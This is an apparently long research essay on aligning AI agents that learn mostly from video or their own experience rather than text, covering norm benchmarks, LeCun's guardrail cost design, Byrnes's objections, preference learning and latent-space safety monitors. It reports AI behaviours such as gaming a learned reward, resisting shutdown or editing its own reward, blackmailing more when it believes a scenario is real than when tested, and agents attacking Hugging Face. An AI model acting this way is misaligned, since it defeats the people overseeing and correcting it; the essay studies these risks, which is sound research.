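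Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 100 questions. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperception. Retrieving similar examples from the rest of the benchmark raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, but randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%. All the annotators were American, so the benchmark's answers reflect one country's norms.

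Models can also confuse what people are doing with what they should do. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an extra option to 543 EgoNormia questions. When the option was an action from an unrelated video, GPT-4o chose it 10% of the time and a Gemini model about as often. When it was an action visible in the same video, GPT-4o chose it 35% of the time and Gemini 52%, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 63% to 32%. If a video shows people stepping over a fallen cyclist, a model that makes this mistake might recommend doing the same.

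Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar problem with emotions. In one of their clips, a man smiles with tears in his eyes while a woman in a hospital gown comforts him. The model detected the smile but misinterpreted it as joy. People scored 17.2 points higher than the best model on the 994 questions in *VIBE*, though the team had chosen clips because they were difficult for models.

More recent models still make less use of visible behavior than people do. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models and several panels of people could tell if two people in a 20-second conversation already knew each other. The human panel's majority vote was right for 63.5% of 96 pairs with sound alone and 71.9% with video. The best model scored 66.7% either way. The differences between the panel and the best model were small enough to be due to chance, but only people did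 reliably better with video.

In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi, 2026), models including Gemini 3.6 Flash had to predict whether a passer-by would take something from a robot's tray or put something on it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.77 and the best model 0.57. That model did best with a single cropped picture, and its score dropped when it also received the video. With video, models often relied only on whether the person was approaching. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports a large gap between people and 18 models at spotting a robot's social mistakes in 403 real conversations.

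These tests consist of questions about a scene, so a model can do well on them and still misbehave when carrying out a task. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 simulated scenes in which a planner could reach its goal politely or rudely, for example by waiting in a queue or cutting through it. The instruction gave only the goal. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the plans reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the relevant norm only 24.7% of the time.

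Compliance rose when the prompt mentioned a broad category, such as traffic rules, and rose further when it gave the exact rule. So the models could often follow the norms but didn't apply them without a reminder. For Gemini 3 Pro, a description of the relevant objects and people helped more than a list of general norms retrieved from a large database. The models seem to have learned the rules and to recognize the objects, but they don't always connect the two. In the park example, such a model might recognize the bag and label theft as wrong, yet miss that the bag belongs to someone.

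Developers are improving this with further training. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that Google's robotics models beat Gemini 3.0 Flash on tasks based on injury reports, by 6% with text and 10% with video. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 is better still at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They also report that it stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and restarted it once the area was clear. Stopping when a person comes near is useful, but it is simpler than working out whether a bag has an owner.

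### A vocabulary or a value prior

Judging from how these methods work and the test results, different kinds of text contribute different things.

| Where text enters | What it mainly adds | Effect on dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Literal captions | Names of objects and actions | None |
| Interpretive captions | Some intentions and judgments, including wrong ones | None by itself |
| Pretrained text encoder | Links between words, including moral ones | Only through the prompt |
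| Guidance | A stronger version of what the caption already adds | Only through the prompt |
| Instructions to a robot | The user's goal | Mostly compliance |
| Language model attached afterward | Norms and judgments in its answers | None on a planner that doesn't use it |
| Joint training on text and actions | Potentially all of these | Possible, but nobody has measured it well |

Captions alone give a model mostly vocabulary. The best argument that they give it more is that the text encoder learned from human writing that considerate people return lost property, so a prompt about a considerate person who finds a bag might lead the generator to show them looking for the owner. SVBench found that commercial generators can already show a boy helping a woman reach her pen when the prompt doesn't mention help. A robot controlled by such a generator could inherit some of this behavior.

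But a prompt about a thief would work just as well, and a plain request to fetch the bag mentions neither character. Given the plain request, the robot would do whatever was most common in the videos, where most people who pick up a bag own it. With a language model, developers can use post-training to make one character the default. They have much less material for doing this with a caption-trained generator, because its captions rarely describe anyone's reasons.

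The vocabulary still lets people specify what they want. A developer can search for every training clip captioned "steals", train a classifier on those clips or tell the robot not to steal. But someone has to decide first that theft matters. The classifier would also have trouble with thieves who act calmly, as the generator does.

Joint training could supply an actual value prior if the text included stories, arguments and advice as well as captions. An agent trained on enough of this text would no longer be text-light, but nobody knows how much would be enough. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, written examples that made up a small share of the training data improved a model's choices, but the rest of the data was also text, so the model could already interpret the examples.

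## Designed objectives and human feedback as substitutes

An agent that learned little from human writing could still get values from its designers. They could write down what it must avoid, build in a reward for treating people well, or ask people to compare recordings of its behavior. All three methods depend on what the agent's world model represents.

### LeCun's costs and guardrails

LeCun wants to write the rules into the agent's objective. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an agent that imagines sequences of actions, predicts the states that would follow, and gives each state *s* a cost:

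$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which designers write by hand and training can't change. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery, as well as social drives such as finding human pain unpleasant. The TC terms make up the trainable critic, which learns from stored experience to predict future intrinsic cost. A critic trained on records of falls can give a high cost to a robot's position at the top of a staircase, before any damage occurs.

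Like V-JEPA 2-AC, the agent looks for the actions with the lowest total cost and plans again after each step. Every module in LeCun's design is differentiable, so the planner can calculate how a small change to each movement would affect the cost and doesn't have to try random movements as V-JEPA 2-AC does.

LeCun has since described the safety terms as guardrails. In a July 2025 conversation published in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said such a system could do "nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", which would make it "safe by construction". In a February 2025 talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted this approach with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning.

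A guardrail in this sense is a constraint, which is stricter than a penalty. Suppose the robot with the sponge gets a penalty of 3 for going around the glass and 1 for going through it, plus *u* for breaking it. If the planner minimizes the total penalty, the robot breaks the glass whenever *u* is below 2. A constraint would rule out breaking the glass however much time it saved. But a realistic world model never predicts a risk of exactly zero, so designers would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

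The 2022 design also has two safety gaps. First, a module called the configurator sets the weights *u* and *v* for each task, so it could reduce the weight on human pain to almost nothing even though the pain term itself never changes. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists the configurator's construction and the critic's training among the details still to be worked out. Second, because planning is slow, LeCun proposed training a fast policy to imitate the planner's choices. When the agent uses this policy, it consults neither the world model nor the cost before acting. Designers could lock the safety weights and check the fast policy's actions too, but the checks would slow the agent somewhat.

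### Writing "do not harm people" as a function

Some guardrails are fairly easy to write. In August 2025, LeCun gave several examples on LinkedIn, which The Decoder reported in *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. One was "Don't swing your arm around when people are nearby", especially while holding a kitchen knife. Designers could write this as

$$v(s) \le v_{\max}\big(d(s),\,k(s)\big)$$

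where *v* is the arm's speed, *d* is the distance to the nearest person and *k* records whether the robot is holding a knife. The speed limit gets lower as the person gets closer, and lower still with a knife. Sensors in the joints measure *v* directly, while *d* and *k* have to come from the camera. The planner also needs their future values, so it has to read them from the world model's predicted features.

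Subservience and empathy, which LeCun also listed, have no such formula. This is the main objection in Byrnes (2023), *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's paper describes these social drives in only a few sentence fragments, so Byrnes guessed how someone might build them. People would watch frames from the robot's camera and rate them from 1 to 10 on whether the robot was interacting with humans, whether anyone nearby was joyful or in pain, and so on. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of these ratings, and the designers would then freeze the network and include it in the intrinsic cost.

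Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they thank it for continuing. The scene could score 10 for joy, company and praise, and zero for pain. He doesn't claim that the AI would necessarily do this, but nothing in the score rules it out. The AI might also find that a video with certain strange textures scores abnormally high, and then resist anyone who tried to turn the video off.

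A planner makes such errors more likely to matter because it searches for plans with low costs. Suppose 1,000 of the plans it considers would hurt someone, and all of them are cheaper than any safe plan. If a guardrail wrongly approves each harmful plan with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance that it approves at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

and the planner will then choose a harmful plan. Errors on similar plans usually go together, so the real figure could be quite different, but 99.9% accuracy on ordinary examples would be little comfort.

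The critic can make the same kind of mistake when it judges an unfamiliar plan. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes accepts that an agent that keeps learning will correct many of these errors as soon as it sees the result. The correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function.

Byrnes also argues that the ordinary drives in LeCun's list work against human control. A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Curiosity raises a similar problem. LeCun told Manyika that when an AI is uncertain what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, much as babies learn about gravity by throwing toys off a highchair. Around people, a safe agent would often need to avoid an action when it is uncertain of the result.

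### LeCun's answer

LeCun doesn't claim to have written the missing functions. In the July 2025 conversation, he said that designing guardrails to prevent dangerous behavior is "not a solved problem", but not infeasible. He expects developers to build systems at the level of a rat or a cat before they reach human level, which would give them time to learn. He thinks the risk will end up about as low as the risk of your next jetliner blowing up, because engineers will refine AI as they refined jet engines. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, pointed out that aviation is heavily regulated. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems also need testing and approval.

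Yann LeCun took the same position in Seoul in October 2026. According to 金融界's Chinese-language report *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), he said that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting, and that achieving this was an engineering problem, though a difficult one.

Gradual development should help a lot to prevent accidents with knives and stairs, since even a cat-level robot can have them. It helps less with deception, which may not appear until a system can model what people believe. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, is more sympathetic to LeCun's architecture, but it suggests changes that might address Byrnes's objections and doesn't defend the original design.

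LeCun's view of the July attack on Hugging Face shows why an agent's objective and guardrails matter. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him saying that "those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and blaming badly designed containment. Better containment would have helped, but an objective-driven agent also pursues the objective it is given. Without a guardrail against breaking into other people's computers, it would have had the same reason to attack, and someone would have had to think of that guardrail beforehand.

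### A reward modeled on human social instincts

Byrnes thinks the problem he describes probably has a solution, because most people have one in their brains. He believes the genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward system with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. If researchers worked out what those lines do, they could put something similar into an AI's reward function, perhaps as the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design.

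In *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch* (2024), he gave a partial account of how this might work. He proposed that innate circuits produce a signal when they detect other people from cues such as faces and voices, and that the brain learns to produce the same signal when we merely think about someone. While that signal is active, the circuits treat the feelings that come with the thought as information about the other person. Imagining a friend's pain is unpleasant, while imagining an enemy's pain can be pleasant.

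Byrnes doesn't reduce this to an equation, but the simplest version would be

$$R = R_{\text{own}} + k\,q\,F$$

where *q* is how strongly the agent is thinking about a person, *F* is how good or bad the imagined feeling is, and *k* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. In essays from 2025, he calls the friendly version sympathy reward. He adds approval reward, which makes it pleasant to think that people we admire would approve of what we are doing. Approval reward is his explanation for why people follow norms even when nobody is watching.

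This reward depends on what the agent is thinking as well as on what happens, unlike the λ term in a planner's cost function. Byrnes considers the dependence on thoughts essential because a reward based only on behavior and its visible results can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things". He expects a capable agent trained on such a reward to learn the second. By contrast, a thief who feels guilty when nobody is watching has a reward system that responds to more than being caught.

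Byrnes has outlined the circuits but has no finished reward function, and he says nobody knows how to write one that would reliably prevent a powerful AI from turning on people. Copying human instincts faithfully would also copy spite and the desire for status. Sympathy can also fail, because people can avoid its discomfort by not thinking about the victim or by not thinking of the victim as a person.

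Even a finished function would need inputs. Someone would have to find *q* among a world model's features, including when the agent's plan affects a person who is out of view. *F* may be even harder to find. People use their own experience of pain to imagine what someone else feels. A factory robot's closest equivalents might be a motor overload and a low battery, which would be little help in modeling a person's grief.

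Even so, Byrnes is less pessimistic than some others who worry about AI takeover. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, by selecting genes that built innate drives. AI developers can write the drives themselves, which removes one step where things can go wrong.

### Learning from people's comparisons

Developers can avoid writing the function if people can recognize good behavior when they see it. In preference learning, a person watches two short clips of an agent and chooses the better one. A network gives each clip a total reward *R*, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns the rewards into a probability:

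$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

Training adjusts the network so that it gives higher probability to the choices people made. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to earn more of the learned reward.

The formula also gives the size of the reward difference. If, in 90% of comparisons, people prefer a clip in which the glass survives to a faster one in which it breaks, the difference is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.33, so estimating one such trade-off takes few labels.

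Learning rewards from human comparisons is difficult when everyone agrees. If all 100 people prefer the clip in which a child isn't hurt, the best-fitting difference in reward between the clips is infinite, so in practice its size depends on whatever limit the developers put on the network's output. The comparisons show that hurting a child is worse but not how much worse, and a planner needs that number to weigh the harm against a large gain. Researchers could ask about harder trade-offs, but many people would refuse to say how much of another benefit, such as clean kitchens, would justify an injury.

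Byrnes expects preference learning to fail for a different reason. He says human feedback only has to choose among behaviors a language model already has, and a KL penalty keeps the model from changing too much. An agent that learns all its behavior from the reward would have to optimize it much harder, and so would find the reward's errors. Byrnes argues that a better learning algorithm would then produce a competent agent with strange goals. This is his answer to an imagined critic who says over-optimization is harmless because a language model that over-optimizes a learned reward just starts printing "bean bean bean". The drawer experiment with Robometer gives him some small-scale support, since the robot that exploited the score got better at opening the wrong drawer rather than acting incoherently.

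### How many labels this takes

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues (2017) made learning from human comparisons practical in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Raters compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, needed only 50 comparisons for a backflip, partly because the robot first explored different movements without reward.

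| Study | Input | What people judged | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Joint positions and speeds | Standard movements by simulated robots | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues | Joint positions and speeds | Backflip | 900 |
| Lee, Smith and Abbeel | Joint positions and speeds | Backflip | 50 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Screen images | Atari games | 5,500 per game |
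| Garcia and Isik | Video | Similarity of social scenes | 49,484 in total |

The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and Garcia and Isik didn't test how few judgments would have been enough. But the studies with the fewest labels gave the network the relevant quantities directly. A backflip, for example, is a simple function of the body's height and rotation, which the network received as inputs.

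The number of human comparisons needed to teach an agent a concept such as injury depends on how its world model represents that concept. As a rough illustration, suppose the model describes each scene with 1,000 numbers, one of which tracks injury. Finding the right one takes at least log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. If raters make mistakes 10% of the time, each comparison provides at most 0.53 bits, so about 19 well-chosen comparisons could be enough. If the information is spread across all 1,000 numbers, training has to estimate 1,000 weights, which takes 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons under a common rule of thumb of 10 to 20 labels per weight. If the numbers don't contain the information at all, no amount of labels will help unless training also changes the world model.

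At four seconds each, 20,000 comparisons take about 22 hours, which any company could manage, but finding the right clips is harder. If one clip in 1,000 shows an injury, only about one random pair in 500 includes exactly one such clip, so getting 19 useful pairs would take about 9,500 random ones. For a harm that appears in one clip in a million, it would take 9.5 million pairs and more than 10,000 hours. Developers would therefore have to search for or stage rare harms, which means deciding in advance which harms to look for.

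Raters also can't judge what a clip doesn't show, such as whether a patient agreed to be moved. Longer clips and background information would help, but each comparison would take much longer than four seconds.

### Monitoring and constraining world models

Some researchers now build safety checks directly on a world model's features. The closest to LeCun's proposal is *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) by Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy. They wanted a robot arm to avoid failures that are hard to define by hand, such as spilling the contents of a bag. They trained a classifier on the world model's features, so that ℓ(*z*) is negative if the features *z* show a failure. They then calculated

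$$V(z) = \min\Big(\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big)$$

where *f* predicts the features after action *a*. If *V* is negative, the robot has already failed or can no longer avoid failing. The filter lets another policy or a human operator control the arm, and takes over when their next action would lead to such a state. This is a real guardrail for something nobody could easily write as a formula. But people can label a spill from a picture, and the method depends on the world model predicting spills correctly.

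A follow-up, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), treats unreliable predictions as failures to avoid. LeCun's account of curiosity lacks this cautious response to uncertainty.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one critic for reward and another for safety costs. It uses the lowest of several estimates for reward and the highest for cost, which makes the agent less likely to underestimate danger. The method learns from costs observed during training, so it still needs a cost signal when harm occurs.

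Researchers have also tried to detect when a world model is about to fail. In *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026) measured how each part of LeWorldModel responded to small changes in its input during its block-pushing and two-room tasks. In some attempts, the encoder represented the goal correctly but the predictor barely responded to it, and the plans in those attempts almost always failed.

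The team's monitor could detect this before the agent moved, without any labeled failures. With distant goals, the planner succeeded in 18.8% of attempts at the block task and 34.8% at the room task. Setting a closer goal for the attempts the monitor flagged raised success to 26.4% and 48.0%. Doing the same for an equal number of random attempts raised it only to 22.8% and 38.4%, so the monitor was picking out the plans that benefited more from a closer goal.

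Neither task involved people or harm, but a guardrail could fail in the same way. An encoder might represent a child in the robot's path while the predictor fails to predict what the arm would do to the child. A probe on the encoder would then detect the child, but the guardrail would still approve the movement because the predicted features show no injury.

### Features for people, harm and consent

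The three approaches ask for different things from designers and from the world model.

| | Guardrails | Social-instinct reward | Comparisons of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What designers supply | A function and a limit for each danger | Innate cues and code that responds to them | Labels, and clips that show the problem |
| People | Must be detectable in predicted states | Must be detectable in the agent's thoughts | Must be distinguishable in features |
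| Harm | Needs a measurable definition | Relies on the agent having feelings to compare | Limited to what raters notice |
| Consent | Needs a separate signal | Not yet specified | Mostly invisible in short clips |
| Tested so far | Spills, toppled objects, simple costs | Not in a capable AI | Movements, games and robot tasks |

Guardrails are probably the best choice for physical dangers that designers can list, and comparisons are better for qualities that people recognize but can't define, such as graceful movement. Developers could combine the two by learning a reward from comparisons and setting hard limits on the agent's speed and force. Only Byrnes's approach tries to make an agent care about people in situations nobody anticipated, and it is the furthest from working.

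Consent is difficult for all three because so little of it is visible. Designers could require a signal the robot can't mistake, such as a button the patient presses before the robot may touch them. That would prevent many accidents, but it wouldn't protect a patient who pressed the button because someone lied to them.

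## Whether to prepare for text-light agents now

Nobody has built a powerful text-light agent, and none of the possible substitutes for a text value prior is ready for one. Safety researchers can start working on the problem now, or wait until such an agent looks likely and spend the time on language models. The value of starting now is roughly a product of three factors:

$$V = P \times U \times G$$

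*P* is the chance that text-light agents become powerful. *U* is the share of the work of aligning them that language-model safety research would leave undone. *G* is the share of that remaining work that researchers will do only if they start early. The product of the three, *V*, is the expected share of the alignment work that researchers would do only by starting early.

### A rough calculation

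Nobody has measured any of these factors, so the numbers are illustrative. With *P* at 20%, *U* at 60% and *G* at 10%, *V* is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 1.2%. Any one research program makes a small contribution, so a value this low doesn't rule out an early start on text-light agents. If the same researchers could solve 0.5% of the problem by working on language models instead, the early start would be worth more than twice as much.

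The table varies one factor at a time and holds the other two at their middle values. The last column shows the value of each factor below which the researchers would do better to stay with language models.

| Factor | Low value | High value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*, text-light agents become powerful | 5%, so *V* = 0.3% | 60%, so *V* = 3.6% | 8% |
| *U*, work left undone | 30%, so *V* = 0.6% | 90%, so *V* = 1.8% | 25% |
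| *G*, gain from starting early | 1%, so *V* = 0.12% | 30%, so *V* = 3.6% | 4% |

Doubling any factor doubles the answer, so the factor with the widest range of plausible values matters most. That factor is *G*, whose range changes the answer 30-fold, compared with 12-fold for *P* and threefold for *U*. A low *P* or a low *G* would reverse the decision, but a low *U* would not. Someone with different ranges could rank the factors differently. But *G* is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how much warning researchers will get and on whether work done today will fit systems that don't exist yet.

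### The chance that text-light agents become powerful

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. He expects a different, more brain-like kind of AI to become superintelligent, probably in 5 to 25 years. His main evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, science and computers without being given training data on them, so some learning method can do this, and he thinks language models lack it.

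In a February 2026 interview, he admitted that language models were more powerful than he had expected. He still thought that millions of them, sealed away for thousands of years, would not build up new sciences as people did. Since then, OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture and other open problems. This weakens the idea that language models struggle with anything new. But the proofs extended a field that people had already created, so they don't settle his claim.

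An agent could also have the problem he describes without being text-light. He expects a brain-like AI to lack the direct imitation of human writing that gives language models their human habits, but such an AI could still read every book ever written. His view therefore supports a somewhat lower *P* than it first appears to.

Some researchers at companies that build language models also take seriously the possibility that methods will change. In *What comes after AGI?*, Google DeepMind scientist Genewein (2026) lists technological paradigm shifts as one of four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models and more data, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself.

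Investors are also funding alternatives. Apart from AMI Labs, the largest investment is in Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by David Silver, who developed AlphaGo at DeepMind. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round ever. The company plans to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that will run out. He argues that a language model released into a world where people believed the Earth was flat would keep believing it, because it couldn't check for itself.

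Sequoia has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, and two of its partners, Huang and Lin, describe the company's method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is supposed to learn everything from its own experience, starting with basic movements. If Silver builds this, it will be much further from human text than anything AMI Labs has published. The agents will learn in simulations, so they may not even see video of real people. That would make them more like DORA, the Diplomacy agent that trained without human games, than like V-JEPA 2.

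Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google will supply computing infrastructure for Silver's company. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is investing in the company alongside the state-owned British Business Bank, and offers the companies it funds access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In its announcement, Sovereign AI praises systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data" and doesn't mention any safety conditions.

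Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Silver's mentors, is trying something similar. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* says Sutton and his cofounder think the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, Silver's simulations may not prepare an agent for the real world.

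Some investors expect these methods to work, but their funding is weak evidence that they will. The strongest systems of December 2026 are built on language models. People also want robots that take instructions in words, so an agent that can't understand language will be harder to sell. Tran describes SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that followed instructions in simulated worlds it had never encountered.

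But a robot can understand instructions without getting its values from text. Developers could use a language model to translate "fetch the cup" into an image of the goal without changing the planner's cost function. Demand for spoken instructions therefore makes it unlikely that an agent will be trained on no text at all, but it is much weaker evidence against an agent whose behavior depends little on text.

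### What language-model safety research would leave undone

No one appears to have counted how much safety research concerns systems other than language models. The closest estimate is a guess by Byrnes, who wrote in 2025 that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. As a spot check, he scrolled through an alignment research forum and passed 20 posts before finding one that wasn't about language models or based on the assumption that they would keep scaling. Byrnes himself works on the neglected systems, and his figure describes what people assume rather than what they study. But even if the share of people who don't hold this view is three times what he guessed, about 85% of the field still holds it.

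Some of this work would carry over to text-light agents. Better containment would have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face whatever the agents had trained on, and people can still compare clips of an agent that can't read. Other methods would fail completely, because developers can't give such an agent written principles, add documents about well-behaved AI to its training data, or read its reasoning for signs of doubt. Byrnes compares the two kinds of AI to airplanes and rockets, and says expertise in designing one doesn't necessarily help with the other.

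His own argument suggests that more might carry over than this comparison implies. He thinks that if language models could keep learning for years in fields where no human data exists, developers would have to select whatever changes got results, and the models would gradually become ruthless. If so, solving this problem for language models will also solve part of it for text-light agents, and *U* will be lower.

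Government rules have a similar gap. Tran, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology in July 2026, found no comprehensive assessment of what world models mean for national security. The US standards agency NIST wrote its generative AI risk profile mainly with language models in mind. Safety institutes developed their tests for systems whose answers and reasoning people can read. A JEPA predicts lists of numbers, so some flaws may appear only once a robot acts on its predictions.

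The US military's manual for testing AI-enabled systems doesn't include checking whether the simulated world a system trained in was realistic. Tran suggests that if testing before release works less well, regulators may have to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability, or on monitors that can step in while the system is running. Tran's primer supports the claim that current tests fit world models badly, but it mostly covers weapons, sabotage and infrastructure, and has little on whether such systems would follow norms.

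Silver told WIRED that simulations will help with safety because his team can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. This is a sensible test, and bullying weaker creatures would be a clear warning. Good behavior would be harder to interpret. The self-play driving agents learned to take turns because it benefited them, and an agent might spare a weaker creature for the same reason. The test would need to include creatures that the agent could harm without any disadvantage to itself.

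The agent might also realize it is in a simulation. Tran cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded a scenario was real, but only 6.5% when it thought it was being tested. An agent with a good world model might be even better at telling the difference.

Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Ventures, one of Ineffable's investors, argues that Silver's approach could make alignment easier because it depends less on human behavior. His argument has some merit, since such an agent would never read stories about AI taking over, but it would also miss the good examples that helped most in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

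### Whether an early start would help

Byrnes expects very little warning. He thinks a new kind of AI will look unimportant until it can do something impressive that language models can't, and that superintelligence will follow within two years, after at most about 30 person-years of further research. He also expects training to need only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, so governments couldn't control it by watching data centers. If he is right, researchers who wait for clear evidence will have almost no time to prepare, and *G* could be large.

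A critic replied that a new method would first appear in a weak and inefficient form, running on huge computers. Developers would combine it with language models to get results sooner, and everyone would see it coming. The critic's example was Go programs, which took years to go from amateur to champion level. Byrnes answered that the weak stage will happen, but nobody will pay attention because language models will be better at everything useful. Another reader accepted that the first stage could be long and asked why the second should be short. Byrnes answered that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that the remaining improvements, such as more speed and more copies, are easy once someone has found it.

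So far, video-trained planners have improved in visible steps, such as the 20-point gain in grasping from V-JEPA 2 to V-JEPA 2.1. This fits the critic's view better, though Byrnes would say these systems haven't reached the stage he describes.

LeCun agrees with Byrnes that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, so both would give *P* a high value, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. According to Forlini, LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and considers the recent incidents "totally preventable". He also says that people in AI safety usually have an agenda, by which he means effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long warned about AI. Byrnes, when pressed for a number in the February interview, put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, with many caveats.

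LeCun's remarks about motives don't show that the fears are wrong, and Byrnes's 90% is a judgment rather than a calculation. Their substantive disagreement is about *G*. If engineers can refine guardrails while AI is still no smarter than a cat, as LeCun expects, special preparation would add little. On Byrnes's view, that stage may be over before anyone learns much from it. Even if LeCun is right that the danger is preventable, companies may not do what is needed to prevent it, just as OpenAI didn't prevent the July attack when it could have.

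A hospital robot that handles patients roughly would be reason enough to prepare, even if there were no risk of extinction. LeCun's engineers would have to deal with that problem too, so they would do much of the early work themselves, and it would matter whether they published it.

Secrecy affects *G* in two ways. Ineffable confirmed its new hires to Kahn but declined to comment further, and WIRED's reporter found Silver "cagey" about what the simulations would look like. Outsiders will therefore get less warning, which makes starting early more valuable. But they also can't study the systems that matter, so their early work is more likely to address the wrong problems.

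Early preparation has been partly misdirected before, since the AI safety worries of the 2010s didn't fit language models well. Byrnes thinks those worries will apply to whatever comes next. Someone less confident could conclude that researchers are bad at predicting which architecture to prepare for, and should favor work that would be useful for several.

Current systems also cause more urgent problems. Language-model agents carried out the July attack, and work on these systems suffers when any researcher leaves it. Byrnes doesn't dispute this and encourages people who worry about language models to keep working on them. The practical disagreement is whether a few percent of the field should work on something else, which would be enough people to run the studies below.

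### Video models with and without captions

Researchers could train four copies of the same video encoder on the same clips, with on-screen writing blurred and the sound removed. The first would get no captions, the second literal captions such as "a man takes a bag", and the third captions that include judgments, such as "a man steals a bag". The fourth would get captions shuffled among the clips, to check that any benefit comes from what the captions say rather than from the extra training.

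The team would then film about 500 pairs of scenes in which people make nearly the same movements but only one scene in each pair breaks a norm. For example, a man might ride away on a woman's bicycle after she hands it to him in one scene, and while her back is turned in the other. The team would train a probe on some pairs and test whether it can identify the violation in others. If each of the 500 pairs were tested in turn, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, so a 10-point difference between encoders would be clear.

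As a rough estimate, training each encoder on 64 processors for two weeks would take about 21,500 processor-hours. At $3 per processor-hour, training all four would cost about $260,000. If 20 people judged each pair, the study would need 10,000 judgments, about a fifth as many as Garcia and Isik collected.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All four encoders do well | Silent video teaches more about norms than expected, and the remaining problem is getting agents to act on it |
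| Only the encoders with meaningful captions do well | Captions can supply much of what is missing, and fairly cheaply |
| Only the encoder with judgments in its captions does well | Developers need to choose captions for their moral content |
| None does well | Agents need longer videos, much more text or a different source of norms |

A good score would show only that an encoder can tell theft from borrowing. The next study would test whether that ability makes an agent easier to train to behave well.

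### Equal post-training for different agents

The Cosmos Institute's test compares agents trained with and without human content. A fair version would avoid written instructions. Researchers could instead show both agents the same demonstrations and train both on the same human comparisons of clips.

Comparing three simulated household robots would be better than comparing two. One would start from a vision-language model, one from silent video of people, and one from video without people, such as footage of machines and moving objects. All three should have networks of the same size and train on ordinary chores until they succeed equally often, because a clumsy robot could look inconsiderate. People would then compare clips of the robots in ten situations, such as waiting for someone to pass or leaving another person's belongings alone. The most important results would come from ten situations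 that the robots had never trained on.

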